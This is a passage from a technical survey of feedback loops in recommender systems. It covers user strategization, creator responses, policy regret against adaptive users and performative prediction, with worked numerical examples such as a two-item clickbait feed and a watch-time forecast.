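Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people use a recommender differently depending on how they are told it works. The 657 participants used a music player built for the study. Everyone heard randomly chosen songs, and only the description of the algorithm differed. People who read that it gave particular weight to likes and dislikes used those buttons on an average of 11.7 songs in a five-minute session, compared with 6.4 for people who read that it gave weight to listening time.

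Some participants may just have done what they thought the researchers wanted, but the listening-time group's instructions did not mention the buttons, and it still used them less than a group that got no information about the algorithm. In a separate comparison, people who expected personal recommendations at the end gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than people who did not. They also clicked more on the player's other controls, although nobody had told them that those mattered. Nearly half of the participants said they did such things on real platforms, and some kept several accounts for different moods.

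*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes TikTok users who follow and share to change other people's feeds and resist the suppression of marginalised identities. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models people who ignore some recommendations to keep their preferences from drifting.

It is less clear how well this works for the user. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models someone who decides sensibly whether to start watching but then can't easily stop. Suppose tempting videos hold this person for 20 minutes and more rewarding ones for 10, and the algorithm maximises viewing time. The algorithm will favour the rewarding videos only if the user refuses the tempting ones more than half the time, giving up whatever enjoyment they offered. Shirali finds that only users who plan far enough ahead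 will think this worthwhile. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to plan.

### Creators and the supply of items

A recommender can change which items exist, because creators decide what to make partly by looking at what gets shown. In 2022 Instagram began to favour video over pictures. In *The impact of recommender system changes on production and consumption of news*, Bauer and Soulié (2025) followed 20 French newspapers and magazines through the change, using more than 23,000 posts. Likes and comments on video posts rose by about 45% relative to picture posts, and the outlets increased the share of posts with video by about 5%. A general move towards video could explain some of this, although they found no upward trend in engagement with the outlets' videos before the change.

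Publishers may change their headlines too. Shen (2025) found that major US newspapers gave their online headlines a stronger political slant than their print ones, and that the gap narrowed immediately after Facebook announced a major change to its algorithm. The French outlets took longer to respond. Their largest increase in video came only after Instagram had promised to reconsider. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024) describes a three-week live test in which the number of popular creators active each day was 0.2% lower in the first week and 0.48% higher in the third. A test lasting a few weeks could therefore miss most of the creators' response.

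Creators who get too little exposure may stop producing content. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives an example in which 200 of 210 units of exposure go to a creator with broad appeal. The other ten go to a niche creator whose work is especially valuable to one small group. Every user gets their favourite content, but the niche creator's audience is too small, so the creator is likely to leave, and the small group would then lose its favourite content. Guaranteeing every creator a minimum of exposure would keep the niche creator, but it would also force the platform to show a third creator whose work no group prefers.

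A platform can also use the creators' response deliberately. In the model of *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), the platform may show some viewers content that isn't worth their time, because the extra audience encourages creators to make better content for other viewers.

Krauth (2022), in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, models creators who compete for exposure and finds that more exploration leads them to cluster around content with broad appeal. Jiang and colleagues found that exploration usually slows the narrowing of a user's interests, but they did not model how creators change what they make in response. If creators cluster as they do in Krauth's model, the same exploration might leave that user with less variety.

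### Two hard cases

Suppose 20 of every 100 items in someone's feed are about politics, and the person clicks on six of those 20. The platform then removes politics from the feed, and the clicks stop. P(a | x) for politics is now zero, so the log no longer contains information about how this person would respond to it. An analyst who counts clicks by topic would see an apparent loss of interest in politics, but in the model of Jiang and colleagues, interest in an item doesn't change while the system isn't showing it.

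The platform could find out by putting a few political items back at random. If the person still clicks on about 30% of them, only the feed has changed. If the rate is 10%, the person's response has changed too, but this doesn't show why. An election may have ended, or the person may have found a better source of news or be avoiding political items to keep from getting more. Comparing this person with similar people whose feeds kept their political items would help rule out the election. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment that used both exposure and conversion rates to help separate changes in the feed from persuasion.

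In the second case, a platform's predictions become more accurate on average because the people it predicts badly have left. Suppose it predicts correctly 90% of the time for 800 users and 60% of the time for the other 200, for an average of 84%. If 150 of the second group quit, the average rises to 88%, although the predictions are no better for anyone and only P(x) has changed. Weighting the two groups by their original sizes gives 84% again.

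That correction works only if the platform can tell the groups apart. If its records describe both groups in the same way, P(x) will look unchanged, and the departures will look like a change in P(y | x, a), as if users with those characteristics had become more predictable. Following the same individuals over time would expose the mistake, because accuracy for each person who stayed would not have changed.

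In the steady state of Ma's model, the number of users multiplied by (1 − average quality) is the same for every algorithm, so a platform can't raise average quality in the long run while losing users. This result assumes that better recommendations make people stay. A platform could still improve its predictions while losing users, because a viewer who skips everything is very easy to predict.

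## Regret when users react to past recommendations

Online learning guarantees can hold for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent has picked to make the learner fail, so the data need not come from a fixed distribution. But the usual guarantee compares the learner with alternatives on the history that the learner itself produced. If users react to past recommendations by getting bored, changing their tastes or leaving, a learner can meet this guarantee and still end up with a worse feed than an alternative would have produced.

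### Learning without a fixed distribution

In each round t, the learner shows one of k items and incurs a loss between 0 and 1, say 0 for a click and 1 for a skip. A bandit learner sees the loss only for the item it showed. No algorithm can promise a small total loss, since users might skip everything. Theorists therefore measure *regret*, the learner's expected total loss minus the total loss of the best single item in hindsight:

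regret = E[Σₜ fₜ(Xₜ)] − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y)

Here Xₜ is the item the learner shows in round t, fₜ gives the loss for each item in that round, and y is a single item shown in every round. Regret is *sublinear* if the regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds T grows.

EXP3, a standard algorithm, picks items at random and gives more probability to those that have done well. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, quote a bound of √(7Tk log k) on its regret over T rounds with k items, whatever the losses. With two items, the bound is about 99 over 1,000 rounds and about 3,100 over a million, which is about 0.003 per round.

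An *oblivious adversary* fixes the losses for every item and every round before the game starts. Exogenous shift fits this description. With an *adaptive adversary*, the losses may also depend on the learner's past choices. A reader who clicks less after a disappointing article is an adaptive adversary in this sense, even without any hostile intent.

In the adaptive case, the loss in round t is a function of all the choices so far, fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ). An adversary is *m-memory-bounded* if the loss depends only on the current choice and the m before it. An oblivious adversary has m = 0. The reader of the two-item feed has m = 1, because the loss depends only on the current item and the one before it.

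### A thousand rounds of the two-item feed

Suppose the feed shows clickbait for 1,000 rounds. Readers click on 30% of clickbait that follows clickbait, so the feed earns about 300 clicks. The regret calculation replaces the item in each round with a substantive one but assumes the previous item was still clickbait. Readers click on 20% of substantive items that follow clickbait, so the substantive items would earn about 200 clicks. Clickbait is therefore the best fixed choice on this history, and the regret is zero. But a feed of only substantive items would have earned about 500 clicks.

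The standard measure is just as misleading about the good feed. Users click clickbait 70% of the time after a substantive item, so on the history of an all-substantive feed, clickbait would have received 700 clicks. No feed could get those 700 clicks, because every clickbait item would have to follow a substantive one.

| Feed | Clicks earned | Clickbait on the same history | Substantive on the same history | Regret | Shortfall against an all-substantive feed |
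|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clickbait | 300 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| All substantive | 500 | 700 | 500 | 200 | 0 |

A better algorithm for minimising regret would not help, because each substantive item earns 0.1 or 0.2 fewer clicks than clickbait would have earned in the same position. A feed with small regret must therefore consist almost entirely of clickbait. Over a million rounds, EXP3's regret bound allows an average of at most about 31,000 substantive items, or 3% of the feed.

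### Policy regret

Arora and colleagues proposed *policy regret* to fix this. It compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had made the same choice from the start, with the adversary reacting to that choice. The two measures differ only in their last term:

regret = E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)]

policy regret = E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y)

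Against an oblivious adversary they are equal. In the two-item feed, the policy regret of showing only clickbait is about 200 clicks.

Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can achieve low regret either by reducing its own loss or by making the alternatives look bad. Recommending clickbait makes the alternatives look bad when it lowers the click rate of substantive items from 50% to 20%.

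Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) prove in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that low policy regret does not imply low regret, though policy regret might seem the more demanding of the two. In their example, if a player's previous two actions were the same, repeating that action earns ½ and switching earns 1. If the previous two actions differed, any action earns 0. Always playing the same action is best and earns ½ per round. But with that history held fixed, a different action would have earned 1 in almost every round, so the regret is about ½ per round. Any player with sublinear regret in this game has linear policy regret.

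The same paper shows that the conflict disappears in a two-player game if both players use low-regret algorithms that are stable, meaning that their choices change little when the opponent's last few moves change. EXP3 is stable in this sense, but the reader of the two-item feed is not, because a single clickbait item cuts the chance of a click on the next one from 70% to 30%.

### A user who never forgets

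With unbounded memory, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret. The proof by Arora and colleagues takes any learner and finds an item y that it shows first with some probability p greater than zero. The adversary then sets these losses:

- In round 1, every item has a loss of 0.
- In every later round, every item has a loss of 1 if the first item was y, and 0 otherwise.

The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1). Showing any other item from the start would have given zero loss, so policy regret grows in proportion to T. With two items, the learner shows one of them first with probability at least one half, so policy regret is at least about 500 over 1,000 rounds. Standard regret is zero because all items have the same loss within any round.

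This adversary is like a viewer who opens an app once, dislikes the first video and never returns. The learner can't fix the mistake, even if it later learns what the viewer likes. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible user, but a learner may still do well with users who forget past recommendations or return after a bad one.

### Holding each choice for a block

If memory is bounded, a simple change to an existing algorithm is enough. Arora and colleagues divide the rounds into blocks of length τ, longer than m. The algorithm picks one item per block, shows it in every round of that block, and learns only from the block's average loss.

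In the two-item feed with blocks of five, a clickbait block averages 38% after a substantive block and 30% after another clickbait block. A substantive block averages 50% after another substantive block and 44% after a clickbait block. Substantive items now look better whichever block came before, although clickbait looked better in every comparison of single items.

The proof adds up three costs:

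1. The algorithm plays T/τ blocks as if each were one round. If its ordinary regret over J rounds is at most R(J), this contributes τR(T/τ).
2. Ordinary regret judges an alternative y by switching to it at the start of a block, after the learner's actual history. Once y has run for m rounds, the adversary remembers nothing else and reacts as if y had been there from the start. The two comparisons can differ by at most m per block, or Tm/τ in total.
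3. An incomplete final block costs at most τ.

Longer blocks reduce the second cost but leave the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For EXP3, Arora and colleagues set τ = (7k log k)^(−1/3) T^(1/3), and the policy regret is then at most

(m + 1)(7k log k)^(1/3) T^(2/3) + o(T^(2/3))

where the last term grows more slowly than T^(2/3). In general, an algorithm whose regret grows as T^q ends up with policy regret that grows as T^(1/(2−q)). Bandit problems with convex losses go from T^(3/4) to T^(4/5), for example.

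For the two-item feed over a million rounds, the blocks are 47 items long and the main term of the bound is about 43,000 clicks, or 0.043 per round. This is 14 times EXP3's ordinary regret bound, but it applies to the shortfall that matters. Over 1,000 rounds the main term is 427 clicks, which is too large to be useful, because showing only clickbait loses just 200. A viewer who watches 100 videos a day takes ten days to reach 1,000 rounds and 27 years to reach a million. The method may do much better than its bound, but the theorem alone guarantees little for a single viewer.

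Arora and colleagues did not know whether the slower rate was necessary. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) showed that it is, up to logarithmic factors. The paper studies a learner that incurs an extra loss of 1 each time it changes its choice, which is a form of one-step memory. In the paper's construction, the losses of all items drift up and down together, and one item is always better by about T^(−1/3). A low loss from one item could mean that the item is good or that all losses are low at the moment, so the learner has to switch back and forth to find the better item.

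Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the better item has an advantage of 0.01 per round. Finding it takes about 10,000 switches, and never finding it also adds about 10,000 to regret. If the learner could see every item's loss after each round, regret with switching costs would be only about √T. But *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) shows that other bounded-memory adversaries can still force regret of T^(2/3) if losses may drift. Seeing how a reader would have responded to every item today does not show how they would respond after a different week of recommendations.

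### Models of how users react

These theorems allow for almost any user reaction within the memory limit. A platform that knows more about how its users react can sometimes learn faster, or achieve low regret against a stronger benchmark than always recommending the same item.

Khosravi, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *Preferences Evolve And So Should Your Bandits*, describe a user by one hidden number q between 0 and 1, roughly how happy the user is with the platform. Item i gets a click with probability rᵢq, and showing it moves q towards the item's own long-run level bᵢ:

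q ← (1 − λ)q + λbᵢ

Suppose λ = 1, so that only the last item matters. A tempting item has r = 1 and b = 0.2, and a worthwhile one has r = 0.4 and b = 1. Showing only the tempting item gets 20%, and showing only the worthwhile one gets 40%. Alternating between them gets 54%, because the worthwhile item restores the user's mood before the tempting one is shown. An algorithm with low ordinary regret treats q as given and settles on the tempting item.

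So even an algorithm with zero policy regret against the best single item would miss some clicks here. Khosravi and colleagues compare the learner with the best sequence of items, and prove that algorithms with low ordinary regret can fall short of that sequence by an amount proportional to T. Their own algorithms have regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when the state hardly moves over the whole period or follows the last item almost exactly. At speeds in between, the regret is of order T^(2/3). To use these algorithms, the platform must know roughly how fast users change.

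In *Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory*, Ann, Choi and colleagues (2026) let each item also affect how the user responds to similar items, through boredom or growing interest. They prove that even a recommender that knows the user's true preferences can have linear regret if it always picks the item with the best immediate response. For the version with linear rewards, earlier work had proved a regret rate of T^(3/4). By analyzing a block of items as one joint decision, they prove a rate of √T for the same algorithm. The new rate is better than T^(2/3) because the platform knows the form of the user's reaction and only has to estimate the underlying preferences.

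Many feeds offer several items and let the user pick. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, model a platform that shows the user a menu of k items out of n. The user picks one with probability proportional to its current score, and the scores depend on how often the user has picked each item before. The platform's reward for each pick may change arbitrarily over time.

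Their algorithm has regret of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors, under three conditions:

- Every item keeps a score of at least k²/n, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. With menus of five from 100 items, even the least popular item must always score 0.25.
- The platform can work out the user's behaviour everywhere by observing it near one balanced history. This holds, for instance, if scores are polynomials of limited degree.
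- The learner competes only with mixes of picks that are diverse enough and that some choice of menus could produce whatever the user's history.

Under the last condition, a mix must be available from every history, so its value doesn't depend on what the learner showed before, and the problem with ordinary regret does not arise. But this also excludes any strategy that works by gradually changing the user. Agarwal and Brown prove that no algorithm can have sublinear regret against the best fixed way of choosing menus, even if it is given an exact model of how the user's preferences respond. Some menus do well late only if the platform commits to them early, before it can know whether the rewards will justify doing so.

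They take this as an argument for diverse recommendations, since users who go far down a "rabbit hole" may be hard to bring back. The result supports only the narrower claim that diversity makes the learning problem easier. Whether diverse recommendations yield more reward than the excluded strategies depends on the user.

A platform's choices also affect who arrives. In *Bandit Learning with Positive Externalities* (Shah, Blanchet and Johari, 2018), each visitor comes once, and the platform can't see what they like. The probability that the next visitor prefers item a is proportional to (Sₐ + θₐ)^α, where Sₐ is the number of past successes with that item, θₐ is its initial popularity and α is the strength of the attraction. For example, if a music site starts with θ = 1 for both jazz and folk and has nine successes with jazz and none with folk, the next visitor prefers jazz with probability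 10/11 when α = 1 and 100/101 when α = 2.

Shah and colleagues compare the learner with a platform that shows the best item from the start and attracts its own audience, so they are in effect measuring policy regret. They find that UCB, a standard algorithm that shows the item with the highest plausible success rate, has linear regret. If UCB tries the best item on a few visitors who happen not to like it, the item's estimated success rate falls. Meanwhile, successes with other items attract more people who prefer those items, and with positive probability the best item never earns a success.

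Random exploration before committing to one item also fails when α is above 1, because the audience can shift too far towards the wrong item. Shah and colleagues avoid this by showing whichever item has the fewest successes until the evidence clearly favours one item, which keeps the audience balanced.

Early mistakes raise regret even for the best algorithm, because it must try each item on the order of ln T times to find the best one, and the other items' successes keep attracting people who like them. With α = 1, the lowest achievable regret grows as (ln T)², compared with ln T when past successes don't affect who arrives. This is still far below linear, even though the model has unbounded memory, meaning that the audience depends on every past success. In this model, a platform can win back an audience by showing the right item for long enough.

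*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends policy regret to episodes of several steps, with a hidden state that the learner sees only through partial signals. The opponent reacts to the learner's last m policies. The paper's motivating examples are driving, trading and cybersecurity, but the learner could also be a recommender and the opponent a user whose mood the recommender can't observe directly.

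Arora's algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data and deploys the policy that looks best under the most favourable of them. It holds this policy for up to 2, 4, 8 and so on episodes, ignoring the first m − 1 each time so that the opponent can adjust. If the new data contradict the model, it stops early and picks again. The policy regret grows as √T up to logarithmic factors, and Arora proves that no algorithm can achieve slower growth in T.

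The result is consistent with the T^(2/3) lower bound because its assumptions exclude the drifting losses that the bound relies on. The opponent must follow one fixed rule and respond smoothly to changes in the learner's policy, and short runs of observations must be enough to infer how the hidden state behaves. A user whose tastes change after the birth of a child does not follow a fixed rule, and one who quits as soon as clickbait exceeds half the feed does not respond smoothly.

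The bound also includes a measure of the model's complexity. For models stored as plain tables, Arora's estimate of this measure contains a factor equal to the number of possible combinations of signals in a short window. If each side has ten possible signals and the window is three steps long, this factor alone is a million.

### How long people remember

Bounded memory is a reasonable approximation for some reactions. Khosravi and colleagues based their update rule on experiments with Google's ads by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), who showed some users a different mix of ads and tracked how often they clicked. The change in click rate followed a curve of the form A(1 − e^(−βt)), which moves quickly at first and then levels off. This suggests that the influence of each past ad fades gradually, with no sharp cut-off.

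A learner can treat fading memory as bounded if it ignores the small influence that remains. With λ = 0.01 in the model of Khosravi and colleagues, an initial difference between two users falls to 1% of its original size after about 460 items. *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory* (2022) also proves policy-regret bounds when past influence shrinks by a constant factor each round. Arora extends the 2026 result to this case.

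With two items to recommend and a memory of m = 460 items, the main term of the block method's bound for EXP3 exceeds T until T reaches about 950 million. A learner that knows m can choose better block lengths. For one version with linear losses, Arora, Dekel and Tewari obtain a bound that grows with the cube root of m instead of with m + 1.

A shorter user memory can make learning harder. *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2023), a follow-up on menus, studies users whose older choices affect their preferences less. When memory is long, preferences move slowly enough for the platform to measure them, and it can achieve sublinear regret for any smooth preferences. When memory is short, regret for some smooth preferences must grow faster than any polynomial in the number of items, even if the rewards never change.

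In the comics experiment by Leqi and colleagues, the gap in ratings between the rotating order and the block order tended to widen over the 50 comics among people who did not read comics daily. Their ratings may therefore have depended on more than the previous comic or two, because such a short-lived effect would probably not have kept growing. The experiment can't show whether the effect outlasts the session.

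Other reactions do not fade. Someone who discovers that they like instrumental jazz may know it for life. The hardest case is when users leave the platform. *Batched Bandits with Crowd Externalities* (2021) studies a platform whose past choices determine how many users return for the next batch, and notes that careless exploration can leave it with no users. Longer blocks increase this risk, because a platform that keeps a poor feed for a month to let users' memory of the old one fade may lose some of those users before it finishes measuring.

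## Repeated retraining and performative prediction

The engineers of the two-item feed kept retraining their model and ended up with accurate predictions and a feed full of clickbait. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a mathematical theory of when repeated retraining converges and what kind of model it converges to.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the name "performative prediction" to the philosophy of language. Someone who says "I apologize" performs the apology by saying it. Similarly, a navigation app that predicts the fastest route can send so many drivers along it that it becomes slow.

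### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters. The *distribution map* D assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of the data that follow its deployment. Under the i.i.d. assumption, D(θ) is the same for every θ. The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the data that it produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ appears twice, because a new model changes both the predictions and the data that test them. Retraining ignores the second effect. It takes the data from the current model θₜ as given and finds the best fit to them:

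θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data its deployment produces returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.

A small invented example separates the two. A platform makes a single forecast θ, between 0 and 4, of how many minutes people will watch a video. The higher the forecast, the more the platform promotes the video. Viewing times have mean 1 + 0.5θ and variance 4 − θ, so a higher forecast makes people watch for longer and also makes them more alike. If the platform deploys θ, the expected squared loss of any forecast φ on the resulting data is

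(4 − θ) + (1 + 0.5θ − φ)²

The first term is the variance, which no choice of φ can reduce. The second is the squared gap between the forecast and the mean. Retraining closes that gap by setting φ to 1 + 0.5θ. Starting from a forecast of 0, repeated retraining produces 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching the stable forecast of 2. At that forecast, people watch for two minutes on average, as predicted, and the loss is 2.

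Setting φ equal to θ gives the performative risk, 5 − 2θ + 0.25θ². It is lowest at θ = 4, where it equals 1.

| Deployed forecast | Mean response | Variance | Performative risk | Forecast after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 (stable) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 4 (optimal) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

At the optimum, everyone watches for exactly three minutes and the forecast is always wrong by one minute. This forecast still has the lowest loss because deploying it makes users perfectly predictable. Retraining would undo this, because an engineer who saw that every response was 3 would expect a forecast of 3 to cut the loss from 1 to 0. But deploying that forecast raises the loss to 1.25, and further retraining brings it back towards 2.

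Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. For one choice of parameters, a forecast of 0.5 + θ for heads leads to an actual probability of 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable model forecasts 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, and the coin lands heads 77% of the time. The optimal model exaggerates the probability of heads but has a slightly lower squared loss, 0.183 against 0.188, because its forecast makes the coin less random.

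A model is "optimal" only with respect to the chosen loss, and if that loss is lower when outcomes are easier to predict, the optimal model may be bad for users. In the two-item feed, the best click forecast has a squared error of 0.21 if every item is clickbait and 0.25 if every item is substantive, so the all-clickbait feed scores better even though it gets fewer clicks.

Engineers can check whether a model is stable by refitting it to the data its deployment produces. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data it would produce. Stability thus corresponds to low regret, and optimality to low policy regret.

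### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex. As a function of θ, it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ everywhere, so each dataset has a single best model.
- The loss is smooth. Its slope with respect to θ changes by at most B for each unit of change in the data or in θ.
- The data are not too sensitive to the model. Moving θ by a distance r moves the data distribution by at most εr. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.

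If ρ = εB/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ.

In the proof, two models a distance r apart produce data distributions that differ by at most εr. Because the loss is smooth, this difference changes the slope of the expected loss at any given model by at most Bεr. Strong convexity then ensures that the two retrained models are at most Bεr/γ, or ρr, apart. When ρ < 1, retraining therefore brings any two models closer together, and repeated retraining converges to the same model from every starting point.

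In the watching example, refitting depends only on the mean response, which changes by half a minute for each minute the forecast changes. The distance to the stable forecast therefore halves in every round, and ten rounds reduce it about a thousandfold. If each round multiplied the distance by 0.99, the same reduction would take nearly 700 rounds.

Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between stable and optimal models. If the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, the two models are at most 2Lε/γ apart. This is a good argument for ordinary retraining when the model has little influence on the data, since the stable model is then close to optimal. When the influence is large, the bound allows a wide gap.

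Repeated retraining may never converge if the loss is convex but not strongly convex. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ makes the outcome y equal to εθ, where ε is positive. If θ is positive, y is positive too, and the best fit is −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, so the best fit becomes 1. Retraining then alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

Retraining can also fail to converge when a small change in the model causes a large jump in the data. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 0.5 and 1 if it is lower. Whatever the platform predicts, a different prediction would fit the resulting data better, so no single forecast is stable and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence of such a jump among school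 students in Wisconsin. Schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and the students' actual chance jumps at the cutoff. A feed with one top slot can have the same problem, because a tiny change in two videos' scores can change which one fills the slot.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the platform choose at random among several models. They call a mixture stable if no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produces. If a learner deploys T models in turn, a uniform mixture of those models is stable to within the learner's regret divided by T, however users respond to the models. The error shrinks at a rate of 1/√T for convex losses and 1/T for squared loss, up to logarithmic factors.

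One low-regret method is to retrain on all past data instead of only the latest. In the example with the jump at 0.5, if the first forecast is 0, the next ones are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, and they eventually settle near 0.5. Half of the later outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so no fixed forecast could do much better on the same data.

The result also holds when the data depend on the whole history of deployed models, but it has the same weakness as ordinary regret. The all-clickbait feed had zero regret, so it counts as stable even though it is the worse feed.

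Randomness is hard to avoid when the model strongly influences the data. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once ρ rises even slightly above 1, finding a single stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists think that problem probably has no efficient algorithm. The result holds even with a quadratic loss and data that shift linearly with the model.

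The original theorem also does not cover most neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. Two networks with different parameters can make identical predictions, and users would respond to both in the same way. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore lets the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters.

### Watch time that the forecast helps to create

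Recommendations can be self-fulfilling, because people watch what the platform promotes. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies this with a simple model of watch time. For each video,

expected watch time = s + βf

where f is the forecast of the deployed model, β is the strength of its influence, and s is a *stable signal* that does not depend on the model. Under squared loss, retraining replaces f with s + βf.

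Suppose s is 4 minutes and β is 0.5. Starting from a forecast of 0, repeated retraining gives forecasts of 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 minutes, approaching 8. The gap between forecast and actual watch time shrinks from two minutes at a forecast of 4 to one minute at 6 and half a minute at 7. Engineers who track prediction error would see steady improvement, even though in the limit four of the eight minutes come from the signal and four from the forecast itself.

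If β is 1.2, the forecasts are 4, 8.8, 14.6, 21.5 and so on, growing without limit. Real viewers have limited time, so the linear model must eventually fail.

Hardt brings such forecasts under control with *regularisation*, here a penalty of δf² that discourages large forecasts. The update becomes

new f = (s + βf) / (1 + δ)

Retraining converges from any starting point if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, and the limit is s/(1 + δ − β). With a signal of 4, β of 1.2 and δ of 0.5, the forecast settles at 13.3 minutes. Actual watch time is then 20 minutes, so the forecast is too low by design. If β is the same for every video, though, each forecast settles at the same multiple of its signal, so ranking videos by forecast gives the same order as ranking them by signal.

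Hardt concludes from results of this kind that if a click depends 90% on display ranking and 10% on item quality, repeated optimisation will eventually settle on quality, though convergence can be slow. In a version of the model where the platform rescales its forecasts to a fixed overall size after each round, Hardt's bound on the forecasts' misalignment with the signal shrinks by a tenth per round in the 90/10 case, so reducing the bound tenfold takes 22 rounds.

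The conclusion also assumes that the influence is similar across videos, which is doubtful. Prominent placement may do much more for a comedy clip that people watch on impulse than for a lecture they would search for anyway. Suppose the clip has a signal of 4 and β of 0.5, while the lecture has a signal of 5 and β of 0.2. Without a penalty, the clip settles at 4/0.5 = 8 minutes and the lecture at 5/0.8 = 6.25, so the clip ranks first even though the lecture has the stronger signal. Both forecasts are accurate, so measuring prediction error would not reveal the problem. Hardt acknowledges that forecasts need not correspond to the signal when influence differs between items.

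In this example, a penalty δ above 0.7 restores the right order because smaller forecasts have less influence on watch time. This works only if people respond to the size of the forecast. If the platform uses forecasts only to order its videos, shrinking them all by the same factor doesn't change what users see. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that, more generally, extra regularisation can eliminate the equilibria worth finding.

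Hardt offers another way to recover the signal, which needs only three successive forecasts. In the sequence 4, 6, 7, the second step is half as large as the first, so β is 0.5. The signal is then 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4. The method works separately for each video and does not require the forecasts to converge. A platform could use it to rank videos by the estimated signal instead of the forecast.

But the method can fail if the signal changes between rounds. Suppose the signal rises from 4 to 5 before the last round, perhaps because of a holiday. The forecasts are then 4, 6, 8. Both steps are 2, so the calculation gives a β of 1 and a signal of 2, both badly wrong. Hardt notes that consecutive steps no longer identify β when conditions vary over time.

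Even a correct estimate of the signal may not measure quality, because the signal includes everything about a video's appeal that does not depend on the forecast, such as a misleading thumbnail.

### Simulating the loop

Researchers can't easily rerun a platform's history with different models, so they often simulate it. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. In each period, ten new items appeared and each user consumed one item. Users chose according to their own preferences and the items' positions in a ranked list. A user would choose the tenth-ranked item over the first only if it was more than six times as appealing.

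Chaney and colleagues compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an "ideal" one based on each user's true tastes. In simulations lasting 100 periods, they trained the recommenders either once, after 50 periods, or in every period after the tenth. They averaged the results over ten runs.

Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user whom the recommender ranked as most similar, measured how alike the two were by the Jaccard index, and compared the result with its value under ideal recommendations. The index is the number of items both users have consumed divided by the number that either has consumed. If two people have each watched ten videos, five of them in common, the index is 5/15, or one third.

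After a single round of training, paired users became slightly too alike, but the effect soon faded. With repeated training, all four common recommenders made them more alike than the ideal one did. The excess kept growing without a matching gain in utility, the simulation's measure of how much users benefited from what they consumed. Users with lower utility were generally more like their partners, perhaps because the recommender's simplified model of tastes fitted them badly.

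Tastes never changed in the simulation, so the feed homogenised behaviour only through what it showed people and in what order. In the model of Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, recommendations change people's interests. If viewing histories on a real platform become more similar, either effect could be the cause.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, based their simulations on purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening histories from 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They tested eight recommenders, retraining each one monthly for 24 simulated months. Each time a user chose an item, the choice came from the recommender's top 20 with a fixed probability, the *adoption rate*. Otherwise the user chose independently. They used adoption rates of 0, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, and ran each configuration five times.

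The "diversity paradox" in the title is the claim that recommenders broaden what each person consumes while narrowing what people consume collectively. Both can happen if everyone tries the same new things. Barlacchi and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if consumption is spread evenly over items and approaches 1 if it is concentrated on very few.

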